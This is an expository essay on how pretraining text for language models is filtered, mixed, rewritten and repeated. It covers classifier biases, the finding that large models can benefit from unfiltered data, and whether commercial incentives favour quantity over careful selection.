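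Which pages work better depends on the test. On easy science questions, models trained on the educational pages scored 51, against 43 for those trained on the merely coherent ones. On LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a story passage, the models trained on educational pages scored two points lower. The FineWeb team faced the same trade-off and chose its threshold of 3 as a compromise between tests of knowledge and tests such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

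A developer who knows which test matters can select pages for it directly. Ideally, the developer would compute each page's influence, which is how much adding the page to the training data would lower the model's loss on the target. Nobody can retrain a model for each of billions of pages, so researchers use estimates and stand-ins. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe one method that predicts how close each page is to the evaluation tasks. They also tested another, CRISP, which sorts web pages into thousands of clusters and samples from them to match the target set. CRISP produced higher test scores than an ordinary classifier filter when the target was the test itself, but the classifier did better when the target was a general collection of good text. Selecting for a test can improve the skill it measures, but it also makes the score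 a weaker guide to anything else.

### Hand-picked sources against the filtered web

Besides choosing pages, a developer has to decide what share of the training data should come from the web, books, papers, code and encyclopaedias. Some teams set these shares by judgement, and others try several mixtures on small models. One automatic method trains a small model and raises the share of the sources on which it lags furthest behind a reference model.

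Penedo, Malartic and colleagues doubted the view, held by most researchers until 2023, that a good model needed a lot of hand-picked text. Each hand-picked source needs its own processing, yields a limited amount of text and may need a licence, so they built RefinedWeb from Common Crawl alone and blocked Wikipedia and similar sites. They trained identical models on RefinedWeb, on unfiltered web text, and on The Pile, a popular collection that was only 18 per cent web pages. The scores are averages over six tests, mostly of common sense and simple science.

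| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English web text before filtering | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| The same after rule-based filters | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| RefinedWeb (also without duplicates) | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| The Pile | 53.4 | 57.9 |

Filtered web text beat the hand-picked collection at both sizes. In larger runs, models trained on RefinedWeb matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models of similar size. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi acted on the finding when it trained its Falcon models, and *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that web text made up 84 per cent of their training data. The tests did not cover programming and barely covered mathematics, so they do not show that a developer can leave out code and technical papers.

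In the DCLM study, Li and colleagues took four web datasets and replaced a third of each with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, Stack Exchange answers and code. This raised the CORE score by 2.2 points for C4, an early dataset with simple filters, and by 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM's own filtered text. At least on these tests, the added sources were worse than the web pages they replaced once the filter was good enough.

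These results complicate the claim that commercial pressure favours quantity over selection. Hand-picking data is slow and does not scale, so a company in a hurry will avoid it. But automatic filtering takes little compute compared with training, and it gives a company both trillions of tokens and a more capable model. Quantity and careful selection conflict much more when the selection requires human judgement.

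### Rewriting pages

Filters throw away a whole page because part of it is bad. Developers can also rewrite a page, which keeps its content and changes its form. Nvidia built its Nemotron-CC dataset from Common Crawl and, after filtering, used a model to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Microsoft went further for its Phi models and had GPT models write new textbooks.

A model that rewrites pages must generate about as much text as it reads, which takes a lot of compute at this scale, and it may introduce errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UltraX*, reduced both problems by having a small model edit pages instead of rewriting them. A large model first cleaned up sample pages. A program then compared each page before and after, line by line, and converted the differences into commands to delete lines, replace a phrase, insert text, keep the whole page, or discard it. The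 small model learned to produce such commands for new pages, and an ordinary program carries them out. Earlier editing systems could not insert text, and one of them, RefineX, could only delete it, which sometimes left broken sentences.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to five web datasets and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens from each. UltraX had the highest average score on all five. The relative gain was above 2 per cent on several, which would raise an average of 40 to about 41. That is modest, but other teams had already heavily filtered some of the datasets.

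### Whose writing counts as good

Developers usually count a page as good if it resembles a chosen set of examples or if it raises benchmark scores when used for training. *MiniCPM4* (2025), on a family of small models, combines these definitions in the hypothesis that text which improves a model in training should also be good for teaching a classifier what to look for. This often works, but neither definition matches what people usually mean by good writing. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of little help in picking training text.

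In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined the definition of quality as resemblance to reference text. They rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They then compared the scores with census data for each school's location. Articles from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher on average.

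Each of these effects is small when the others are held constant. A doubling of local house prices, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, raised a school's average score by one point. Together, the factors explained about 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Student journalism is also a narrow sample of the web, but the direction of the bias agrees with other work. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites two studies which found that classifier filters may remove good text in dialect or colloquial language.

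Gururangan's team then compared the filter's scores with other standards of good writing. The scores did not differ significantly between news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. For essays from an English-language exam, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored lower than fan fiction.

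OpenAI's filter dates from 2020, and developers now use different examples. A classifier trained on Explain Like I'm Five might well score text containing the word "you" more highly. The general difficulty remains, because any set of examples comes from particular people writing about particular things.

### When the filter misses its own target

Nait Saada and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, showed that a classifier filter often doesn't select pages that resemble its reference set, the examples of good text it is given. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with increasing strictness. As the filter tightened, scores on easy science questions generally rose, but loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose again. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filtering left models worse at predicting the good examples than models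 trained on unfiltered text.

The explanation lies in the score. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how common such a page is in the reference set and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. Suppose that plain factual answers make up 4 per cent of the reference set and 2 per cent of the web, while worked science problems make up 1 per cent of the reference set and 0.1 per cent of the web. The plain answers score 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, and the science problems score 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. The filter ranks the science problems higher although the reference set contains four times as many plain answers. It selects pages that are unlike the ordinary web, and a strict filter drops even the typical contents of the reference set if they look too ordinary.

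This helps on benchmarks because the unusual part of the reference set is closer to exam material. In one experiment, the researchers used a classifier to pick the best 20 per cent of a web collection and treated that as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1 per cent. They then trained a second classifier on the new set, and a model trained on the top 1 per cent of pages chosen by that classifier scored 53.8 per cent. They take this as evidence that filtering can beat training on the high-quality set itself. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the "high-quality set" was a fifth of an ordinary web collection, not a hand-picked library.

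They also proposed a stricter definition of quality, under which clean text is high quality if a model trained on it predicts even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. When they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, cleaner training text mostly passed this test. Text chosen by a quality classifier did not pass. They conclude that such filters mainly remove bad pages and align the rest with benchmarks.

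Style can also mislead a classifier. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages like encyclopaedia entries, telling it to keep all the facts and add none. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two Nemotron-CC classifiers shifted more. Roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the pages, depending on the classifier, rose above the usual threshold.

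One of the pages, a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it, scored 0.52. A rewrite under the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" added no new information about tea but scored 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would qualify it for FineWeb-Edu.

Some of the increase may be justified, since a tidier page can be easier to learn from. But part of it is an error the classifier picked up from the model whose ratings it learned to imitate. Three people rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions as the model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The researchers had picked pages on which rewriting had changed the score most, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

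### The four documents again

Below are predictions of how two real filters would judge the pamphlet, the forum reply, the virology paper and the novel from the first section, based on the filters' published design and known tendencies.

| Document | GPT-3 filter | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Racist pamphlet, well written | keep | uncertain |
| Forum reply, clumsy but kind | drop | drop |
| Virology paper, accurate | keep | probably drop |
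| Novel about a treacherous AI | keep | probably drop |

The GPT-3 filter would probably give the pamphlet a high score because it is long, political and written in the third person. FineWeb-Edu contains disproportionately many pages on history, culture and politics, so the subject would help there too. Llama's instructions for rating pages included whether a text is "appropriate for educational use", and it might have marked down open racism on that ground. But the instructions award no points for truth, fairness or decency, so a pamphlet that presented its racism as a history lesson could score well.

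The forum reply fails both filters because it is short, uses "you" in every line, and covers nothing on a school curriculum. Rewriting it as an encyclopaedia entry about a user who was advised to rest and phone a friend could raise its score, but the entry would no longer show a model how to speak to a frightened person.

The virology paper and the novel pass the GPT-3 filter because they resemble its examples, which included books and formal articles. They probably fail FineWeb-Edu because the paper is too advanced for schoolchildren and the novel doesn't teach anything. Neither filter measures how dangerous the paper is or how the machine in the novel behaves. If the novelist changed the ending so that the machine stayed loyal to its makers, both scores would stay about the same.

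Quality filters can still change the moral character of a dataset by accident. RefinedWeb, which was filtered with only simple rules and a blocklist, was about as toxic as The Pile by an automatic measure of rudeness. Educational filtering seems to have had more effect. The FineWeb team measured how well its models predicted text from various parts of the internet, which gives a rough idea of what each was trained on. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was generally worse than the FineWeb model at predicting posts from 4chan, Gab (a social network popular with the far right) and the misogynist forums of the "manosphere". It was also worse at predicting tweets in African American English.

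## When filtering helps and when it stops helping

The strictly filtered DCLM dataset holds 3.8 trillion tokens. A developer who wants to train on 30 trillion tokens, as some now do, has to repeat that text about eight times or include pages that the filter rejected. The model learns less from the same text with each pass, and it generally learns less from rejected pages even the first time. The better choice depends on how many passes the developer needs, and therefore on how much compute it has.

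A strict filter can also do harm when enough text remains to train without repetition. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, used an imitation of OpenAI's GPT-3 filter to discard between 41 and 93 per cent of web pages, then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of what was left at each setting. On most of the tests with a clear trend, scores rose as the filter tightened and then fell. Gao suspected Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people select hard on it. As a check, Gao measured the share of pages that resembled books, which held steady until the filter was discarding about 60 per cent of pages and then dropped sharply. Gao did not expect these thresholds to carry over to other filters. Better reference examples have since made strict filtering more useful, but even a perfect filter would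 not solve the scarcity of text.

### How fast good data wears out

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) give a formula for the trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, using a set of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their images. When the model trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, its average accuracy over 18 tasks was 7.5 points higher with the filtered set than with the unfiltered one. Beyond about 450 million samples, accuracy was higher with the unfiltered set. By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

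Their law begins with the usual power law for error:

y = a × n^b + d

Here y is the error, n is the number of samples seen, and a and d are constants. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls, so it measures how useful a pool of data is. On the k-th pass over the same pool, the exponent shrinks to

b_k = b × (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

where τ is the pool's half-life, the number of further passes after which its usefulness has halved.

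Goyal and colleagues ranked the pairs by quality, divided the best 40 per cent into four equal pools, and fitted an exponent b and a half-life τ for each. The exponent was −0.18 for the best pool and −0.10 for the fourth. After four passes, the best pool was less useful than the fourth pool was on its first pass. A half-life of four passes would produce that result, because the best pool's exponent would go from −0.18 on the first pass to −0.11 on the fourth and −0.09 on the fifth. The poorer pools had shorter half-lives, which the researchers took as a sign that those pools were less varied.

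Suppose a developer has enough compute to show a model about 77 million samples, which is six times the 12.8 million pairs in each pool in these experiments. It could use the best pool six times, or the best three pools twice each. By the fitted curves for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, the best pool alone gives the best results up to about 100 million samples, so the developer should make six passes over it. Between 100 and 350 million samples it should use the best two pools, and beyond that the best three. The first switch comes after nearly eight passes, although fresh data from a weaker pool becomes more useful than another pass over the best pool well before then. The switch comes later because a developer who fixes the mix in advance shows the model weaker data from the start, and the added variety takes a while to make up for that.

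These crossing points are unlikely to hold for text. CLIP learns by comparing each pair with other pairs, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Goyal and colleagues warn that with a pool ten times larger, the reversal might come much later. The general idea still applies to text. *InfoLaw* (2026), a scaling law fitted to language models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, is based on the same intuition that as good text is repeated, its benefit falls towards that of poorer text the model hasn't seen.

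### Repeating the best text

Good text stays useful through many repetitions if the developer adjusts the training settings. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared the final DCLM dataset with the collection it came from, a version of RefinedWeb about ten times as large. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, the Chinchilla ratio, and varied both the number of distinct tokens and the weight decay, the usual protection against memorising. The table gives the CORE scores.

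| Passes over the DCLM text | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Ten passes lowered the score by 6.1 points at the usual weight decay, and doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of that loss. With the doubled weight decay, ten passes over the strictly filtered text gave better results than a single pass over the collection ten times larger.

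In this comparison the model was trained on the larger collection only once, because the compute budget allowed no more. Fang and colleagues expected the result to change if text became much scarcer than compute. A couple of passes over the loosely filtered collection would then probably beat heavy repetition of the strictly filtered one.

A developer can also repeat some pages more often than others. Fang and colleagues took a 280-billion-token sample of the DCLM dataset, duplicates included, and cut it to 138 billion tokens in several ways to train 7-billion-parameter models. The model scored 34.1 when the cut preserved the natural pattern of duplicates, and 41.2 when the classifier's score for each page set its number of copies, with up to five copies of the best pages. The Olmo 3 team's uneven repetition of web pages follows the same logic. Other developers repeat a whole collection.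 *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes the Loopie models, which were trained on four passes over about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text because their developers had found that this could work better than one pass over a larger, lower-quality corpus.

How many passes over the same data a model can make without losing much performance depends on its design. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token, while dense models use all of them. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that small dense models lost little up to eight passes, but mixtures of experts began to get worse at four. By 32 passes, the mixtures performed worse than dense models that they easily beat when trained on fresh text. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, prevented much of the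 damage, but no remedy fully matched training on data with no repeats.

The evidence is mixed on how model size affects the best number of repeats. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number rises moderately as models grow. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, also found that the ranking of repetition counts changes with model size, but a 520-million-parameter model did better with eight passes over mathematical text than with sixteen in one of their tests. A developer who sets the number of repeats from small trial runs could easily choose the wrong one.

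### No filter at all

Most researchers in this area ask which text is best for a given amount of compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which is best when compute is unlimited, and concluded that "the best data filter is no data filter". The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" is that simple methods that make better use of growing compute eventually outperform those designed around human knowledge.

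They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the unfiltered DCLM pool, then made five filtered versions of the sample.

| Version | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop-word rule | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition rules | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM filter | 2.1% | 14 million |

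Mohri and colleagues trained dense models of between 15 million and 7 billion parameters on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. They tried many training lengths for each, tuned the weight decay, and kept the best result however much compute it took. They mainly measured the average loss on three other collections, C4, FineWeb-Edu and the machine-written Cosmopedia. All three are much cleaner than the raw crawl, which should favour the filtered versions.

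With the smallest model, the unfiltered text trailed every filtered version except the strictest, even after 100 billion tokens of training (about 150 passes over the sample), and it showed no sign of catching up. With 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text overtook all five filtered versions after enough training, and it did so sooner in larger models. As compute increased, unfiltered text went from the worst choice at the low end of the range to the best at the high end. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text. The English-only version also did worse than the unfiltered text, although the test collections are in English. Scores on three easy question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

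The unfiltered sample still did better than the full DCLM filter when the researchers increased the filtered text from 14 million tokens to 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb version had. They ran this test because 14 million tokens might be far too little text for a model of this size, which would make the first comparison unfair to the filter. The larger amount was generous, because a developer who has run out of web pages can't obtain seven times as many good ones.

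### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues then added obviously low-quality text. In one set of experiments, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together in random order. In another, they shuffled the words within additional web pages. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as much shuffled text as there was in the original sample, so only about a ninth of the training text was intact.

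Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest model but did less damage to larger ones. Random strings came close to harmless, and adding a fifth of the sample's size in them even helped slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorising. Shuffled pages helped more. At 330 million parameters, the models trained on them overtook the one trained on the clean sample after about 11 billion tokens, except in the eightfold case, where the model was still improving when training stopped.

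A shuffled page helps because it is new and still holds some information. If someone scrambles a sentence that names Paris as the capital of France, the two names still occur close together, and a model can learn that they are connected. But the shuffling did some damage at the start of documents. The advantage disappeared when the researchers measured the loss on the first token alone, where the model can't tell whether the page is scrambled.

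To explain why size matters, they analysed a much simpler system, a single linear map whose rank is the number of independent patterns it can carry. The map has to perform several unrelated tasks whose inputs are easy to tell apart. If the rank is at least as high as the number of tasks, the map can perform all of them perfectly apart from random noise, and a junk task doesn't interfere with a useful one. If the rank is lower, the map does best by keeping the patterns that account for most of the error and dropping the rest, so common junk can crowd out something useful but rare. A large language model may similarly process bad text in components that hardly affect how it handles good text, while a small model has no room to keep them apart. The proof covers only a linear map, not a language model, and ignores the limits of a finite dataset, but the account fits the experiments.

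It also indicates which text would still do harm, namely text that looks just like good text and is wrong. If enough pages gave Copenhagen as the capital of France, a model of any size would learn the error. An appendix to the paper works out when a filter helps in such a case. Let p be the share of the relevant text that gives the right answer. Let r be the proportion of wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the proportion of right text that it keeps. The filter then lowers the loss on that question by

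−log(p + (1 − p) × r)

Suppose a filter keeps wrong pages half as often as correct ones, so r is 0.5. It lowers the loss by 0.29 if half the pages were correct before filtering, but by only 0.05 if 90% were. A filter so strict that it removes most of the correct pages on a subject can raise r above 1, which makes the model worse.

To see how common wrong pages are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages matching questions from the MMLU exam and had GPT-5 mini judge them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. Most pages did neither. The check was brief and covered exam subjects with rare keywords, where people have little reason to write falsehoods, so the results might differ for topics like health fads or politics.

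### From a small sample to the whole pool

The sample in the main experiment is about one part in 360,000 of the 240-trillion-token DCLM pool, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples, this time only against the RefinedWeb rules. With a sample of 670 million tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. It needed three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes, and an 80-million-parameter model never reached that point with the 10-billion-token sample. As the pool grows, the developer needs both a larger model and longer training before unfiltered text becomes the better choice.

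The researchers extended these results to the full pool in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter (a ratio they took from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4) or four passes over the pool. Both methods gave nearly straight lines on a logarithmic chart and a crossing point near 10^30 FLOP.

For comparison, the paper cites an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest pretraining runs, based on xAI's 2025 document on Grok 4. Reaching 10^30 FLOP would take about 2,000 times as much compute, or eleven doublings. The paper also cites an Epoch AI forecast of runs of 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which would be 200 times the Grok 4 figure but still only a tenth of the compute needed. If compute kept growing at the rate the forecast implies, nearly threefold a year, the largest runs would reach 10^30 FLOP around 2032.

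Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If such a run made four passes over the pool, or 960 trillion tokens, the model would need about 170 trillion parameters, over 2,000 times as many as Chinchilla. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and go through the pool about 42 times. The two methods give the same compute but very different models, and either model would be expensive to serve to customers.

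The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, and 10^30 FLOP is more than a billion times what the 1-billion-parameter model needed to cross over on that sample. By a rough calculation, an error of a tenth in the slope of the fitted line would change the estimate by a factor of seven or eight. The crossing point could fall within the 2030 forecast or far beyond it. The same experiments suggest that filtering is the better choice until developers reach that point.

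### Later evidence and limits

The closest thing to a replication so far is an experiment by Jha and colleagues, published four months later. They used models that activate 80 million parameters for each token, and found that one pass over unfiltered DCLM text worked better than 32 passes over the strictly filtered version. But among mixes with the same number of repeats, a higher share of filtered text always gave a lower loss. They thought a moderately strict filter would probably work better than either extreme.

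The original study, by Mohri and colleagues, compared five existing filters with no filter and gave every page the same weight. It did not test keeping every page but showing the model the best ones more often, or removing only plainly worthless text. The results show that a large model can learn something useful from the pages that filters discard, but they do not show that using every page equally is the best approach.

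Poolside, a company that builds coding models, loosened its filters while still favouring better text. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), it trained its Laguna M.1 model on over 30 trillion tokens with strict filters and found that it was repeating its best text too often. It concluded that aggressive cleaning is "not optimal for larger token budgets". For its next model, XS.2, it discarded only 25.8 per cent of web documents and ranked the rest, so that better pages appeared more often. The new scoring also recovered about a third of the high-quality documents that the old rules had thrown away. Poolside changed much else between the two models, so their results can't isolate the effect of the filters, though it says smaller experiments confirmed the problem.

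Some of what looks like a benefit of looser filtering may come from correcting bad filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how standard rules, at their usual thresholds, removed substantial amounts of good technical writing from a collection of 97 billion documents. Beam's developers then sorted pages by subject and filtered each group differently. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes testing combinations of several quality labels to find useful pages in the lower tiers of a web collection. The filters ranked in the same order in small trial runs as in larger ones. This consistency doesn't contradict the reversal that Mohri and colleagues found, which appears only when a developer has compute to spare and too little text to train on.

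Several features of real training could move the crossing point. Mohri and colleagues used only dense models. Mixtures of experts tolerate repetition less well, which weakens the case for a small filtered set, but also for the many passes over the full pool that the extrapolation may require. Duplicates are a larger uncertainty, because the whole crawl contains many and a small random sample contains few. When Fang and colleagues built the DCLM dataset from 20 times as many crawl files, the share of near-duplicates rose from 33 to 83 per cent. The 240-trillion-token pool and any filtered version of it therefore contain much less distinct text than their token counts suggest. Mohri and colleagues expect their general conclusion to hold despite the duplicates. The pool also predates most machine-written web pages, and they leave open whether such text will be harmful.

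None of these experiments measured how a model behaves. The models had no post-training, and the researchers judged them by loss and by simple questions about science and everyday situations. A model that had picked up contempt for strangers from the unfiltered pages could have scored just as well. If the low-rank account holds for language models, it may even be a reason for concern, because it implies that a large model stores what it learned from bad text separately from the rest, and a prompt resembling that text might bring it out again.

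## Do commercial incentives favour quantity over quality?

Commercial developers do select their text. Poolside, for example, filtered strictly until it ran short of its best pages. So the claim about incentives has to be that a company under commercial pressure selects less carefully than it should, even if its only goal is a capable model. The argument for this claim has four premises.

1. Web text is almost free, while careful selection is costly.
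2. A developer can predict what it will gain from more text and compute, but not what it will gain from better text.
3. Competition punishes delay, and careful selection takes time.
4. Researchers get less credit for working on data than for working on models.

A company in that position would keep adding text even when better text would improve the model more. The cost of selecting text matters most, because if it were low, a company could afford selection even without a good forecast or a prestigious data team.

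### The cost of choosing

Kandpal and Raffel (2025) write in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers have historically collected most of their training text from the web "for virtually no cost". But training on that text takes a great deal of compute, so the cost of selecting text is best compared with the cost of training on it.

Suppose a developer uses a classifier with 100 million parameters to select training data. The classifier needs about two operations per parameter to score a token, or 2 × 10^8 FLOP. If it keeps 2 per cent of the text, it scores 50 tokens for each one it keeps, which takes 10^10 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that token takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP, so selection adds less than 2 per cent to the training compute.

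The share of compute added by selection depends on the sizes of the scoring model and the model being trained. If the developer is training a model with only 8 billion parameters, selection adds about 21 per cent, although the same dataset can be used to train many models. Scoring with an 8-billion-parameter model would use a third more compute than training the 100-billion-parameter model on the selected data. The FineWeb team therefore used a small classifier to score the full collection.

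A real project also needs compute to find out which filter works. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, gives *FineWeb-Edu* as an example. The scoring run took 6,000 H100-hours, but the total was about 80,000 with all the experiments included. That total would be 1.6 per cent of the 5 million hours in the article's example of a large training run.

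Suppose instead that people selected the text by reading it. A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 50 million hours, or a year's work for 25,000 people, and would cost $1 billion at $20 an hour. If the readers kept only 2 per cent, a developer who wanted to end up with a trillion tokens would have to spend $50 billion on having 50 trillion read.

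Developers can get round this by having people rate a sample and training a classifier on their ratings. The FineWeb team's sample had 460,000 pages. At 1,200 tokens a page, the average in the DCLM pool, people could read that many in about 28,000 hours, for roughly $550,000. A large company could easily pay this. Developers rarely do it, and cost is probably a weaker explanation than Li and colleagues' finding that human ratings of quality were little help in choosing training text.

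So the premise about cost is true of people reading everything, and mostly false of the methods that developers use.

### Forecasting the return

The scaling formula lets a developer estimate the loss after training on another trillion tokens before paying for the run, but no similar formula predicts the effect of changing the kind of text. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, point out that quantity is easy to measure while quality has no agreed definition. Someone asking the board for a larger compute budget can show a curve of predicted loss, whereas someone asking for a larger data budget has past experiments to show, most of them on small models.

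Those experiments are more useful than the premise implies. The DCLM study showed that a developer can learn fairly cheaply from small models which of two filters is better. The size of the gain is harder to predict. Patel and Han suspect that it shrinks in large models, and Mohri and colleagues found that the ranking of filters can reverse when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

Forecasts are much worse for text that people write to order. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, from the period of Meta's Llama 3.1, describes Hugging Face's first purchase of human preference data (pairs of ranked answers), which arrived in weekly batches over six weeks. The team hoped to see improvement by the fourth or fifth week, but the model's test scores barely moved, and the team had to keep collecting data until the contract ended. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects,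 thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on data that never gets into a final model.

Buyers have since become stricter. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies that sell training data, describes model developers who now calculate the return on each purchase. They train with and without the new data and compare the results, which doesn't make the return predictable but lets them learn it sooner. They also blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

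### The pressure of time

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) closely examines Anthropic's filing for its share sale in October 2026. According to this reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to speed up its own research, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Beyond accepting outside evaluators, it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A company has reasons to stress competition when warning investors about risks, but nothing in Anthropic's conduct suggests that it is exaggerating much.

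Whether data selection causes delay depends on who does it. The scoring run for FineWeb-Edu would take six hours on a thousand chips. The experiments take longer because each depends on the last, but a data team can do them while another model is training. The results also stay useful for longer than a model does. *Spend 80%* points out that a dataset from 2024 can still train models in 2026, whereas Meta replaced its first Llama model after five months and its second after nine.

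Work by human experts takes weeks. Lambert recalls having to book work on mathematical reasoning and coding well in advance, because suppliers schedule their workers much as developers schedule their chips. Leaving training chips idle while waiting for better data would be very expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day, although part of that pays for serving customers, which a late dataset would not interrupt.

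Companies also suffer commercially when their models are worse than their rivals'. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the same quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to users disliking several of its models while a rival's impressed them. A company that skimped on data to release a model early might lose more customers than it gained. The race does favour improvements that arrive soon over those that take a year, which is a reason against having people select data slowly, but not against using a classifier.

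Scarce compute can give researchers time to work on data. 硅星人Pro reports that when a research group at a Chinese developer is waiting for its turn to use the chips, its members may all help label data.

### Who gets the credit

The best-known evidence that data work has low status is a 2021 study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, which takes its title from an interviewee's complaint. Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people building AI systems in India, East and West Africa and the United States, for uses such as health care, farming and credit. The interviewees described data work as slow and poorly rewarded, and 92 per cent of them had been through at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data caused failures much later.

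These were mostly small, specialised systems, built before chatbots were a business. But the attitude seems to have been common in the field. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, say that AI researchers have long underrated data and have treated making it as "a low-status activity outsourced to workers in poor countries". Their best example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, because it had learned only from games of Go. The three founded Mechanize, which sells training tasks to AI developers, so they gain if developers value such work more.

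By 2026 the premise looks out of date, at least for data that raises capability. Unnamed people familiar with DeepSeek told 硅星人Pro that nine in ten of its researchers work on data and very few study algorithms. "Work on data" may cover almost anything, but the figure is still very different from what the 2021 interviews described. ByteDance has merged its scattered purchasing and quality-checking teams into a top-level department for data and safety, and Tencent has put one of its best-known researchers in charge of data as well as models.

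### How much better data saves

The case for spending on data is that it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *Spend 80%* expresses the saving as a multiplier, m. If a developer needs 100 units of compute with its old data and 20 with its new data, m is 5. The largest share of the original budget that it could spend on data without losing by it is

α = 1 − 1/m

which in this case is 80 per cent. The article collects multipliers from several projects.

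| Project | What changed | m | Break-even share for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Strict filtering | 7.9 | 87% |
| BeyondWeb | Rewritten web pages | 7.7 | 87% |
| Olmo 3 | Whole data pipeline | 6 | 83% |
| FineWeb2-HQ | Filtering in over 20 languages | 6 | 83% |
| SYNTH | Entirely synthetic text | 10 to 50 | 90–98% |

It concludes that open projects should spend about 80 per cent of their compute on data, and that the field as a whole is underinvesting.

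The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. At the break-even share, a developer has spent its entire saving and is no better off than before. If filtering cuts the training bill from 100 units to 17 and costs 2, the developer should keep the remaining 81 or use them to train a better model. It should spend more on data only if another unit spent there does more good than another unit spent on training. The multipliers show that past data work was well worth its cost, but not that the next round will be.

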